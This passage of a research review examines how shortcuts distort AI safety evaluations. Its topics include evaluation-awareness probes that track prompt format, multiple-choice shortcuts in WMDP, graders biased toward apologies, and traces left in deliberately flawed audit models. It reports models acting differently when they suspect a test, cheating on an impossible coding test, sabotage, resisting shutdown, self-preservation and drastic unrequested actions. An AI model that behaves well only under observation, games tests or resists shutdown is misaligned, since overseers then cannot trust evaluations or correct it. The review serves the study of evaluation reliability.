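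Their baselines covered only two surface cues. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, trained a bag-of-words classifier on the same 400 prompts, and it reached an AUROC of 0.993 on held-out prompts. The testing prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the others are real users' requests, so words such as "choices" indicate a testing prompt, while "write" and "me" indicate a real request. This result shows that a direction that responds only to format could score very well on this dataset, although the classifier's score isn't directly comparable with that of the probe, which never trained on these labels.

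### Separating context from format

Some probes learn from benchmark questions and real chats instead of paired replies, so format can mislead them during training as well. To measure this, Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, built a dataset that crosses context (test or ordinary use) with format (benchmark or casual):

| | Test | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| **Benchmark format** | Questions from the benchmarks MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | ShareGPT requests rewritten as benchmark questions |
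| **Casual format** | Opening lines from MuTual, a dialogue benchmark | Users' requests from ShareGPT, a collection of real chats |

The language model DeepSeek-V3 did the rewriting. Devbunova also matched the benchmark questions and the casual requests in length, so that length could not distinguish them.

The standard probe trained on only two of the four groups, the real benchmark questions and the casual requests. A second probe had paired training, which uses all four groups, so format no longer predicts the label. These are the shares of prompts that each probe classified as tests, using one layer of Llama 3.1 8B:

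| Prompts | Standard training | Paired training |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Casual lines from a benchmark | 0% | 100% |
| Casual requests | 0% | 0% |
| Requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's output changed with format in both directions. Structure affected it more than tone did. The probe flagged almost none of the requests that DeepSeek rewrote to sound academic but left in free form.

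The success of paired training is less certain. Devbunova tested that probe on a random fifth of the same data, in which every test prompt came from one of four benchmarks and every ordinary request came from ShareGPT, so the source still determined the label, as it did in some collections of malicious prompts. The probe could have learned to recognise the styles of DeepSeek's rewrites and MuTual's dialogues. The perfect score on MuTual makes this more plausible, because Devbunova used only the first line of each dialogue, and little besides its origin marks that line as part of a test.

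Neither probe flagged any of 920 prompts from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench. This test is the closest the study comes to evaluating the probes on a held-out source. The failure is hard to interpret because a bare request for something harmful could easily come from a real user, and a model might reasonably assume that it did.

Devbunova studied a single model, and the result does not apply directly to Nguyen and colleagues' main probe, which was trained on paired replies. The wording of the pairs is a more direct concern for that kind of probe.

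### How the wording changes the result

A researcher who wants to contrast testing with use has to choose how to describe each. Noël wrote six descriptions of a test and six of ordinary use, which gave 36 combinations, and wrapped them around identical tasks. Each combination produced its own direction. Noël scored the directions on the 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset with the usual statistic, the largest distance of the AUROC from 0.5 at any layer:

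score = max over layers of |AUROC − 0.5|

A direction that ranks every pair of prompts the wrong way round gets the same score as one that ranks them all correctly.

The table gives scores for four Qwen2.5 models. Every row uses the same description of the test, a trial monitored by an oversight team. The last column is the correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size.

| Description of ordinary use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
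|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A model serving requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher would report that awareness grows with size if they chose the first description, but shrinks if they chose the last. Across all 36 combinations, the correlation ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, and was positive in 21 and negative in 15.

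Correlations over four models could easily be noise. Noël checked this by splitting the 400 prompts in half and calculating each combination's trend on each half. The two sets of trends correlated at 0.78, so much of the difference between wordings is reproducible. Positive and negative trends also appeared across six Qwen3 models and across four OLMo-2 models, although positive trends were more common in each family.

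Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the Qwen2.5 scores. Much more came from the interaction between model and wording, meaning that different wordings ranked the models differently. Adding test prompts does not solve that problem, as a formula from the statistics of psychological testing shows. For k wordings and n sets of test prompts, the reliability of a comparison between models is:

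reliability = M / (M + W/k + I/n + R/(kn))

M is the variance between models, W the variance from the interaction of model and wording, I the variance from the interaction of model and test prompts, and R the remaining variance. In these data, W is about 13 times I. With one wording and one set of prompts, reliability is 0.018. Unlimited prompts would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541. Noël estimates that reaching a reliability of 0.8, a conventional standard, would take about nine wordings even if models differ as much as the published scores suggest.

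The 0.8% figure comes from four models in one family. Their scores, averaged over all the wordings, differed by only 0.023, so the share may be small partly because these models really are similar. In the other two families, the models' share was 2% to 3% for Qwen3 and 13% for OLMo-2. The interaction between model and wording was larger than the models' share in all three families, but its size varies too much to generalise.

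### A direction without content

Noël also measured how high a direction can score when it carries no information about testing. This adapts Hewitt and Liang's control tasks to probes built by subtraction. Suppose aᵢ and bᵢ are the activations for the two replies in pair i. The real direction is the average of aᵢ − bᵢ over all n pairs. The control flips the sign of each difference at random:

d = (1/n) Σ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ), where each sᵢ is +1 or −1

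The control uses the same model, prompts and calculations, but "Yes" and "No" no longer fall consistently on opposite sides.

Noël applied it to four Qwen2.5 models from Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*. The released code contains two prompt layouts and doesn't record which one produced the published results, so Noël tried both. The average control score ranged from 70% of the published score (0.148 against 0.211, for the 0.5B model with one layout) to 116% (0.220 against 0.190, for the 7B model with one layout).

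Controls can score this high because the two classes of prompt differ so much in form that almost any direction separates them a little. Choosing the best of dozens of layers and ignoring the sign raises the score further. Nguyen and colleagues tested their random direction at the layer where the real probe worked best, instead of choosing the best layer for the random direction itself. This probably explains part of the gap between its AUROC of 0.517 and the much higher control scores.

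A high control score means that most of the published score is not evidence that the real direction carries information about testing, though the direction may still carry some. Noël required a published score to exceed the control's average by two standard deviations. One model passed with one layout and two more passed with the other, but none of the four passed with both.

### Does awareness grow with model size?

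Two published studies differ on whether test awareness rises predictably with model size. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, tested 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and reported that awareness rises with size according to a power law. Manek tested 11 models and found no such rule. In the Gemma 2 family, AUROC fell from 0.756 for the smallest model to 0.586 for the largest. In Qwen2.5, it went up and down as size increased and was lowest at 7 billion parameters.

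Noël's reanalysis supports some of these findings and not others:

| Published finding | Reanalysis |
|---|---|
| Scores rise with size (Chaudhary and colleagues, correlation +0.600) | The correlation is still +0.561 after subtracting the gain from choosing the best layer |
| The best layer comes earlier in larger models (Manek) | Resampling the prompts moves the best layer across 26% of the network in the median case, so the data can't settle this |
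| Qwen2.5 7B has a score of 0.190 (Manek) | The score is below the control with both layouts |

The first result passed only the weaker check. Noël could not run the sign-flipping control on those 15 models without their activations. Even if that trend holds, it applies to the score for one wording, and another wording might reverse it. Noël also found that two of the released score files seem to have their layers and prompts swapped, and the sign of a published trend depends on which arrangement is right.

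Chaudhary and colleagues left Qwen models out of their main analysis because the models' scores looked anomalous. They linked the anomaly to reports that these models had been trained on benchmark data. Manek looked for signs that the models had memorised the test prompts and found none. In Noël's data, small Qwen models outscored large ones with 18 of the 36 wordings. Such contamination should affect a model whatever the wording, so the choice of wording could also have produced the anomaly.

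### Asking the model

The simplest alternative is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. Needham and colleagues did this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), using 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of the nine frontier models reached an AUROC of 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of AI agents.

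*EvalDetectBench* updates that study with 746 transcripts and 12 models, the newest released in March 2026. A model answers up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether the output would serve a user or an evaluator, and its score for that transcript is the share of answers that point to a test. AUROCs ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Each company's newest model did better than its older ones.

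Asking a language model whether a transcript comes from a test has an important advantage over training a probe. A probe trained on benchmark questions and chats can learn from the labels that multiple-choice format goes with testing, even if the model has never made that connection. *EvalDetectBench* uses labels only to find the best questions to ask each model, so the model must already associate a transcript's features with testing.

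But the data can still distort the score. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues had six models judge coding sessions from real use, each originally handled by one of the six. The identity of the model that wrote the session explained 11.25% of the variance in the verdicts, and all the judges found Claude Opus 4.5's sessions the most like real use. The choice of whose transcripts represent ordinary use can therefore change how aware a model seems and how models rank. Regenerating up to nine of the last messages did not remove the effect. The researchers recommend using transcripts from the same model family as the model under test.

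Asking also draws the model's attention to the possibility of a test. If this raises its suspicion equally for all transcripts, AUROC does not change, but it may raise suspicion more for some than for others. The model might also answer dishonestly, which neither study tested. The researchers treat the result as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, which assumes the model answers honestly.

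Format also affects models' answers when they are asked directly whether a prompt is a test. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked open models this about Devbunova's four groups of prompts. The best of 32 runs reached an AUROC of only 0.622. Llama 3.1 8B, which had scored 0.644 on Needham and colleagues' chat transcripts, fell to 0.491 because it called nearly every prompt in benchmark format a test.

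Probes and direct questions often identify different models as aware of being tested. Manek used both on the same 400 prompts. Llama 3.2 1B had the highest probe AUROC of the 11 models, 0.873, but only 50.8% of its usable answers were correct, which is about chance. Gemma 2 2B had a lower probe AUROC, 0.756, but answered 77.0% correctly. Across the models that Nayan and colleagues tested, the rank correlation between the two measures was −0.11, indistinguishable from zero. Small models may represent a distinction that they can't put into words, or the probes may detect format that the models don't connect with testing.

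Nayan and colleagues favour the first. They found that a probe kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 on rewritten prompts that sharply reduced the accuracy of some models' answers. But the prompts came from the Situational Awareness Dataset, where word counts alone almost separate the classes, so the rewriting may have left enough surface cues for the probe.

A probe's score also only weakly predicts whether a model will write that it is being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found that probes on six models separated tests from chats with AUROCs above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet the correlation between a prompt's probe score and the model's remarks about being tested stayed below 0.19. At least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no such remark, so the probes had little to predict.

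### Format can be real evidence of a test

A language model can recognise a test partly by its layout. Multiple-choice questions with four options are common in benchmarks and rare in ordinary chats, so a model that treats them as tests will usually be right. If someone rewrites a real request in that form, the model may believe it is a test. Devbunova's 94.5% counts as error because the label records where a prompt came from, but a probe that perfectly tracked such a model's belief would produce the same figure.

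Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small models to classify prompts and explain their answers. Formatting and artificial-looking details made up more than 90% of the reasons given by models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, and about 60% of those given by models with about 12 billion. About 35% of the larger models' reasons involved remembering a benchmark or working out the purpose of the prompt. These explanations may not reflect how the models reached their answers.

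The criticisms of the probes show that a high score can come from format or a lucky choice of wording, so it is weak evidence of awareness. They do not show that awareness is absent. Both Devbunova and Noël make this point about their own results.

Checking a probe properly requires knowing, for each prompt, whether the model recognised a test. Donnelly and colleagues tried to get this information by training Qwen3.5 27B to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it believes it is in an evaluation, without mentioning the evaluation in its reasoning. They then tested ten probes built on the original model, and none reliably predicted the symbol from earlier activations. The further training may have changed the activations enough to make these probes less accurate.

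The model may also use a shortcut when it adds the symbol. Part of its training rewarded it for adding the symbol to answers to benchmark questions and leaving it out of real chats, which again ties the label to format. After training, the model added the symbol to 99.7% of its answers on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions, but to only 5.0% on HarmBench. The HarmBench figure rose to 94.3% when the system prompt also stated that the interaction was an evaluation, so the symbol does not depend on format alone.

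## How test questions, graders and test models distort safety scores

To produce a safety score, someone writes questions, a model responds, and a grader judges the responses. Researchers who test methods for finding hidden flaws also need models with such flaws, and usually train the flaws in. Shortcuts at any of these stages can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

### Questions that models can answer from the options

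WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, estimates a model's hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Its biology part has 1,273 questions with four options each, so random guessing scores 25%.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran a partial-input baseline by giving three language models the answer options for biology questions without the questions. The models scored between 50% and 55%, and always choosing the longest option scored 46%. All three models answered 405 of the questions (32%) correctly, and O'Brien and colleagues classed these as open to shortcuts.

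Their main experiment tested whether filtering hazardous biology out of the training data keeps a model ignorant of it. These are the accuracies of three models that differ in how their data were filtered:

| Training data | All 1,273 questions | The 405 shortcut questions | The other 868 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Weaker filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |
| Stronger filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |

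The unfiltered model looks more knowledgeable on the full benchmark, where it scores almost ten percentage points higher than on the 868 questions. The full benchmark also understates the effect of filtering. The weaker filter removed 42% of the unfiltered model's advantage over random guessing on the full set and 51% on the 868 questions. The stronger filter did better than the weaker one on the full set but slightly worse on the 868 questions, where the gap was only about seven questions.

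A model can sometimes answer from the options alone without exploiting a flaw in the question. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) points out that the model may work out the missing question and then answer it. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives the example of a question whose options are a soda can, styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. Choosing the can because it is the only drink is a shortcut, while inferring that the question is about recycling takes relevant knowledge. To separate the two, *BenchMarker* has language models answer from the options and then guess the question, and another model checks whether the guess matches the real question.

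The results of *Deep Ignorance* support this objection. Removing biology from the training data lowered accuracy on the 405 questions by 17 and 24 points, more than on the other questions. Accuracy should have changed little if the 405 questions tested only skill at guessing. They therefore also measure some knowledge of biology, and discarding them all loses some evidence of that knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues also scored the probability of each answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives, so that it couldn't compare them. The filtered models then scored at about chance. They gave one filtered and one unfiltered model extra training on multiple-choice questions, to check whether the filtered models were simply unused to the format. Both gained only about two points on the 868 questions.

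Guessing can also make a model seem to have recovered knowledge that developers tried to remove. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) examined 28 of WMDP's cybersecurity questions after an attack on such a model. The correct answer was the longest option in 52% of the 21 questions on which the attack raised accuracy, and in 14% of the other seven. Some of the apparent recovery may come from better guessing, though the sample is very small.

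Developers still report scores on the full question sets. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) uses all the biology and chemistry questions to compare its model with others. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses all 408 chemistry questions, on which scores range from 62.4% for Beam to 78.2% for GLM-5.3. The answer options would not affect the ranking if they helped every model equally, but they may give more help to a model that reasons better about them. Publishing each model's options-only score next to its ordinary score would show whether this affects the ranking.

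Fixing a multiple-choice test by making its questions open-ended can itself change safety scores. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested models on the same questions in both formats. Across all its benchmarks, graders counted 772 of 1,100 multiple-choice answers as safe or correct, compared with 843 of 1,100 open-ended ones. In one comparison, however, every model did better on multiple choice, by 7 to 11 percentage points. The rubric for open-ended answers also counts expressions of uncertainty as safe, which may raise the open-ended total.

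Safety tests for AI agents also contain shortcuts. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026) audited tests of guards that approve or block an agent's actions. Command length alone separated honest from malicious behaviour with an AUROC of 0.910. A rule that looked only at which tool the agent used had an F1 of 0.901, but this fell to 0.495 on domains excluded from the data used to create the rule. The score of an actual guard, TS-Guard, fell from 0.902 to 0.719 when each interaction counted equally. These flaws make guards look better than they are, and the paper recommends routinely testing on held-out groups and weighting interactions equally.

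### Models that recognise the test

A model that behaves better when it detects a test will appear safer than it is. But a model that treats its surroundings as simulated may take actions it would avoid in real use, which makes it appear more dangerous than it is. The UK AI Security Institute discusses both possibilities in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). Most of the models studied considered, in a majority of runs, whether the internet services they reached were simulated.

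Baek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, suggest that tests could also exaggerate danger because a model may misbehave when it infers that researchers expect it to. Even when a system prompt told models that they were deployed, they classified between 15% and 55% of interactions as evaluations. Baek and colleagues argue that a scheming model, which conceals bad aims, should behave well whenever it suspects a test, so misbehaviour despite suspecting one points to sycophancy. They concede that a scheming model might not always act on its suspicions, and their experiments on activations could not distinguish scheming from sycophancy.

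The simplest controlled experiment keeps a request the same and changes only what the model is told about the situation. Nayan and colleagues did this with 200 harmful requests and 35 open models. The table shows the average share of requests that the models complied with, according to two graders:

| Added framing | Language-model grader | Keyword grader |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0% | 17.9% |
| A grader will assess the response | 13.2% | 17.4% |
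| The situation is real | 12.2% | 17.3% |

As scored by the language-model grader, announcing an assessment lowered compliance by 4.8 points, and saying that the situation was real lowered it by one point more (see the last two rows). The 4.8-point drop therefore doesn't by itself show that the models behave better when they are told they are being tested. Perhaps both statements make the models more cautious by drawing attention to the stakes.

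A model told that it is being tested may also change its behaviour because it is being watched. To separate the two effects, *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) includes a system prompt stating that responses are logged to improve the service, with no mention of an evaluation. If this prompt changes behaviour as much as an announced test does, monitoring is enough to explain the effect.

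Researchers can also try to change a model's evaluation awareness by altering its activations. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), strengthening a direction associated with evaluation awareness lowered one model's self-preservation rate from 56.7% to 39.9%, while suppressing the direction left the rate nearly unchanged. This suggests that awareness can improve the model's behaviour but had done little to lower its original score. That interpretation depends on the direction representing awareness, which Noël's work on probe wording shows is hard to establish.

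### More realistic scenarios

Other experiments make the whole scenario more realistic. Many use Petri, a tool in which a language model called the auditor invents a situation and simulates the environment for the model under test. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. They measured realism by showing a language model an audit transcript and a transcript of real use and asking which was real. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the model picks the audit, so 50% would mean the model cannot tell them apart.

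The genuine materials raised the win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%. In these audits, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to fix a bug without modifying the tests, one of which was impossible to pass. It cheated about as often as before, and the difference was not significant. This is evidence that realism does not have a large effect on this behaviour. However, each condition had only 50 audits, and the judge still recognised most of them as audits. Kissane and colleagues note that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain whether it is being tested.

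Some tasks look like tests even in realistic surroundings. In a scenario where the model could prevent its own shutdown, using genuine materials alone left the win rate near 0%. Rewriting the scenario alone raised it to 15.0%, and combining the two changes raised it to 19.3%. The judge also found real conversations less realistic when they involved harmful requests. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) warns that models may inevitably suspect a test when given high-stakes tasks they don't yet perform in ordinary use.

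A more recent experiment found larger changes in behaviour. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, had a copy of the model under test criticise each of the auditor's actions, so that the auditor could make them more realistic. One version of the method gave these results:

| Model | Realism win rate | Score for remarks about being tested | Score for concerning behaviour |
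|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66% → 83% | 24% → 2% | 23% → 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% → 35% | 13% → 2% | 10% → 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3% → 11% | 19% → under 1% | 14% → 16% |

The last two columns are average ratings from a language model, converted to percentages, so they are not shares of audits. The change in concerning behaviour for Opus 4.7 is within the noise.

Because the revisions also changed what the models were asked to do, the results don't establish that the models had been hiding misbehaviour when they recognised a test. Requests became subtler and more gradual, and the audits became longer. Sonnet 4.6 refused blatantly harmful requests but went along with similar harm placed inside routine work, a difference that could exist without any awareness of testing.

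In the main experiment, which used a slightly different version of the method, concerning behaviour rose for three models but fell for GPT-5.5. Much of GPT-5.5's original score came from drastic actions nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator after discovering wrongdoing. The realistic audits no longer created the conditions that triggered those actions. Ahlqvist and colleagues also cite a study of Gemini agents in which more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave reduced sabotage almost to zero.

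A cleaner control keeps the task fixed and changes only the surroundings. Ahlqvist and colleagues came close to this by running models inside real coding tools such as Claude Code, with the same starting instructions for the auditor. The score for concerning behaviour rose from 0.31 to 0.41 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and fell slightly for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. They also describe taking real conversations and having the new model write the next response. Models remark on being tested about as rarely in these replays as in real use, but replays can't reveal much about dangerous situations that have not yet come up in real conversations.

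### Graders that mistake an apology for safety

Language models grade many safety tests, and some base their grades on an answer's wording as well as its content. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked 11 models to judge which of two answers to a prompt was safer, using 576 prompts on topics such as self-harm and misinformation.

In their first test, the two answers were identical except that one began with an apology for being unable to respond. The harmful content remained, so the right verdict was a tie. In their second test, the answers came from two different models, and Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant measured how much one model's win rate changed when its answers gained an apology. They also swapped the order of the answers. The table shows six of the judges:

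| Judge | Net preference for the apology, identical answers | Change in win rate from an apology | Change in win rate from order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 | 15 | −4 |
| GPT-4o | 83 | 13 | −15 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 | 10 | −29 |
| Llama 3 70B | 66 | 6 | 18 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | 1 | 13 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | 0 |

A net preference of 100 would mean that the judge always chose the answer with the apology. In the last column, a positive number means the judge preferred the first answer, and a negative number means it preferred the second. The apology had a much smaller effect when the answers differed in other ways, but a change of 10 to 15 points can easily reverse a close comparison. Command R had the opposite bias, so it would make a model that apologises look less safe.

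Answer length affected the judges less than many researchers expect. Making answers longer without changing their meaning shifted win rates by less than 2.5 points for every judge. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest that earlier studies found a stronger preference for length because the longer answers in those studies may also have differed in quality.

These judges are now old, and current models may have biases of a different size. But the problem persists. In 2026 experiments by Feng and colleagues, inserted refusals changed up to 38% of guard models' verdicts. The choice of grader can also determine whether an effect appears. Nayan and colleagues tested 140 shifts in compliance, of which 21 were significant with the language-model grader and only one with the keyword grader.

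A grader biased toward apologies can reverse the safety ranking of two models. Suppose each model answers 1,000 harmful prompts. The grader flags 90% of the harmful answers that don't begin with an apology but only 40% of those that do, and it never flags a harmless answer.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers with an apology | 160 | 20 |
| Harmful answers without one | 40 | 130 |
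| True harm rate | 20% | 15% |
| Caught with an apology (40%) | 64 | 8 |
| Caught without one (90%) | 36 | 117 |
| Measured harm rate | 10% | 12.5% |

Model A is more harmful but gets the better score. More generally, if H is the true harm rate, a is the share of harmful answers with an apology, and r₁ and r₀ are the shares the grader catches with and without one, then:

measured rate = H × (a × r₁ + (1 − a) × r₀)

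Checking the grader against human labels reveals the problem only if the evaluator checks each model separately. In the example, the grader catches 50% of Model A's harmful answers and 83% of Model B's. Dividing each model's measured rate of harmful answers by its catch rate recovers the true rates of 20% and 15%. If the evaluator instead divides both by the pooled catch rate of 64%, the estimates are 15.6% and 19.4%, which still wrongly rank Model B as harmful more often than Model A.

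Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that judges that agreed more with human annotators were not necessarily more robust to surface cues. Besides measuring agreement, an evaluator should therefore add an apology to harmful answers and count how many verdicts change. Combining several judges reduced the biases but did not remove them.

### Traces in deliberately flawed models

To test whether an audit can detect a hidden flaw, researchers need a model whose flaw they already know. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's audit on three models trained to sabotage the company and two benign ones. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither benign model. The benign models matter because a method that flagged every model would also have found the saboteurs. But the test covered only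 five models, and the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal their sabotage.

Training a flaw into a model can also leave traces that make the flaw easier to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) examined 33 models trained this way. Some had learned false facts from synthetic documents, some had been trained on bad medical or financial advice, and others had learned to hide a secret word or to like cats.

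Minder and colleagues ran each model and its original version on 10,000 samples of unrelated web text. At each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference in activations:

δ = average of (h_trained − h_original)

They then translated the difference δ into words and, separately, added it to the trained model's activations while the model was writing. With δ added, a model trained on false facts about baking wrote about cakes when asked for an unrelated joke. δ revealed the topic of the training even though the web text had nothing to do with that topic.

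An AI agent with this information and five chances to question the models identified the broad aim of the training in 91% of cases. The best agent without it managed 39%, even with 50 chances. But the standard for success was low, and for models trained on bad medical advice, naming medicine as the topic was enough. Agents with the information gave a detailed, largely correct description for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for agents without it.

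The traces seem to come from training on a narrow topic. If every document is about baking, a model can reduce its error by always representing baking, even where it is irrelevant. Removing δ made the models worse at predicting their training documents, and made two of the three models tested better at predicting ordinary text. Broad training, such as the kind that turns a language model into a chat assistant, left few traces or none. A method that depends on these traces will therefore look better on deliberately flawed models than on models that acquired a flaw during ordinary training.

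The error can go in the other direction for methods that do not compare a model with its original version. Cooney and colleagues' lie detectors did worse on models trained to lie than on models prompted to lie. In either case, a harmless model trained in the same way on an equally narrow topic is a useful control. A method that flags a model trained on correct medical advice as readily as one trained on bad advice is detecting the training rather than the flaw.

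Minder and colleagues also tried to build fairer test models by mixing unrelated web text into the training data. Adding one unrelated document for every ten on the topic substantially reduced the traces. With equal amounts, no agent averaged more than 2 on the five-point scale for describing the training. But the mixing also weakened the false beliefs that the training was meant to instill, especially in Llama 3.2 1B. Researchers who use this method have to check that a model still has the intended flaw before they count it as a failure when a detector finds nothing.

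## Methods for reducing reliance on shortcuts

Developers can delete a leaked feature, since it won't be available when the model is used. Hospitals do this when they fix the prediction time and discard everything recorded later. Shortcuts are harder to remove. Developers can't filter out the word "how" or every refusal from a guard model's input, because both are part of the meaning the model has to classify. Instead, they try to reduce the model's dependence on such cues by changing the training data, the training objective or the finished model.

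### Breaking the correlation in the data

In the worked example of 1,000 requests, a stock phrase matched the label in 95% of requests and the intended feature matched it in 90%. Suppose a developer adds a copy of every request with the same label, deleting the phrase from the copy if it is present and inserting it if it is absent. The phrase now matches the label in half of the 2,000 requests. Its weight in the best rule falls from 2.94 to ln 1 = 0, so the rule follows the intended feature.

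Some methods require the developer to know which cue the shortcut uses. An alternative is to edit each harmful request to make it harmless, and each harmless request to make it harmful, while changing nothing else. This breaks the link between the label and every cue that the edit leaves unchanged, including cues nobody has noticed.

*SafetyPairs* (Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues, 2025) pairs unsafe images with versions edited to remove only the unsafe element. The unsafe images came from LlavaGuard, a dataset that includes written safety policies and the reason each image violates them. GPT-4o wrote an instruction for each edit, and an image-editing model made four attempts at following it. GPT-4o then answered about five yes-or-no questions on what should have changed and what should have stayed the same. This check rejected 72% of the edits, and the researchers found that 23% of the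 rest were also wrong. The final dataset has 1,510 pairs.

Eight vision-language models averaged 3.3 percentage points lower accuracy on the pairs than on LlavaGuard, and their most common error was to call both images in a pair safe. Helbling and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on 2 to 32 images per class. Adding the edited images improved the classifiers' scores on other LlavaGuard images. Because the test images came from the same dataset, this shows that pairs help when examples are scarce, but not that the classifiers rely less on cues found throughout the dataset.

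The researchers edited only unsafe images, because most have a single unsafe element, while a safe image can become unsafe in many ways. Editing only unsafe examples leaves part of the correlation. In the worked example, the phrase appears in 475 of the 500 harmful requests and 25 of the 500 harmless ones. If the developer adds a harmless version of each harmful request, a request with the phrase is about equally likely to be harmful or harmless, but 95% of requests without it are still harmless. Training only on the harmful requests and their harmless versions would remove this remaining correlation.

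Editing can also create a new cue. Every edited image in these pairs is safe, so a classifier could learn to recognise traces of the editing software. Making irrelevant edits to the unsafe images as well would prevent this.

Some datasets lack one combination of cue and label. WildGuardMix, for example, contains no harmful answers labelled as refusals. The makers of Aegis2 added 5,200 safe answers written by the language model Gemma 2 27B. According to Feng and colleagues, some of these answers refuse directly, while others offer different help, explain the harm or redirect the conversation. Inserted refusals hardly affected the two guards based on Aegis2, but nobody has shown that the added answers are the reason.

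Adding harmless answers without refusals would probably not be enough on its own. If a developer added 5,200 of them to WildGuardMix, the harmful share of answers without refusals would fall from 78% to 53%. The absence of a refusal would then be weak evidence of harm, but every answer with a refusal would still be harmless. The dataset would also need harmful answers that contain refusals, which a developer can make by inserting refusals into some of the 8,341 harmful answers. Inserting them into about 6,900 would make refusals equally common in both classes. A smaller number may be better, because a refusal is partly legitimate evidence that an answer is harmless.

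### Changing the training objective

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, keeps the data and changes what training minimises. A developer divides the examples into groups, usually by combinations of label and cue, and training looks for the model f whose loss on its worst group is smallest:

minimise over f: max over g of E[L(Y, f(X)) | group g]

In the worked example, this reverses the choice between the two features:

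| Rule | Average error | Error where the cue fits the label | Error where it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the cue | 5% | 0% | 100% |
| Follow the intended feature | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Under the group DRO objective, the intended feature scores better than the shortcut because its worst-group error is 10%, compared with 100% for the shortcut. The developer has to know the shortcut cue and record it for every training example. Even then, a network large enough to memorise the exceptions can reach almost zero training loss in every group with either feature, so the objective no longer distinguishes between them.

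Just Train Twice, which Evan Liu and colleagues introduced in 2021, does not require anyone to label the cue in the training data. It has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary model for a short time.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies.
3. Train a second model on the same data, giving those examples more weight.

An early model that follows the cue in the worked example misclassifies 50 requests, and the intended feature classifies 45 of these correctly. If each of the 50 counts three times in training, the intended feature becomes the better predictor. If each counts 19 times, the cue carries no information, and at any higher weight it predicts the opposite label, so the developer has to choose the weight carefully. Zheng and colleagues point out that methods of this kind still need validation examples with group labels to specify which bias to correct.

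Zheng and colleagues tested Just Train Twice without those labels and compared it with their own repair, ShortcutProbe. Once its search has found suspect directions in a model's activations, the repair retrains the model's last layer to classify held-out examples correctly while making those directions poor predictors of the label. The table gives accuracy on the worst group, in percent:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Just Train Twice | ShortcutProbe |
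|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 80.3 | 86.7 | 90.8 |
| CelebA | 45.6 | 40.6 | 83.4 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 22.0 | 60.4 | 75.0 |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 67.0 | 71.6 | 74.3 |
| CivilComments | 58.5 | 68.3 | 79.9 |

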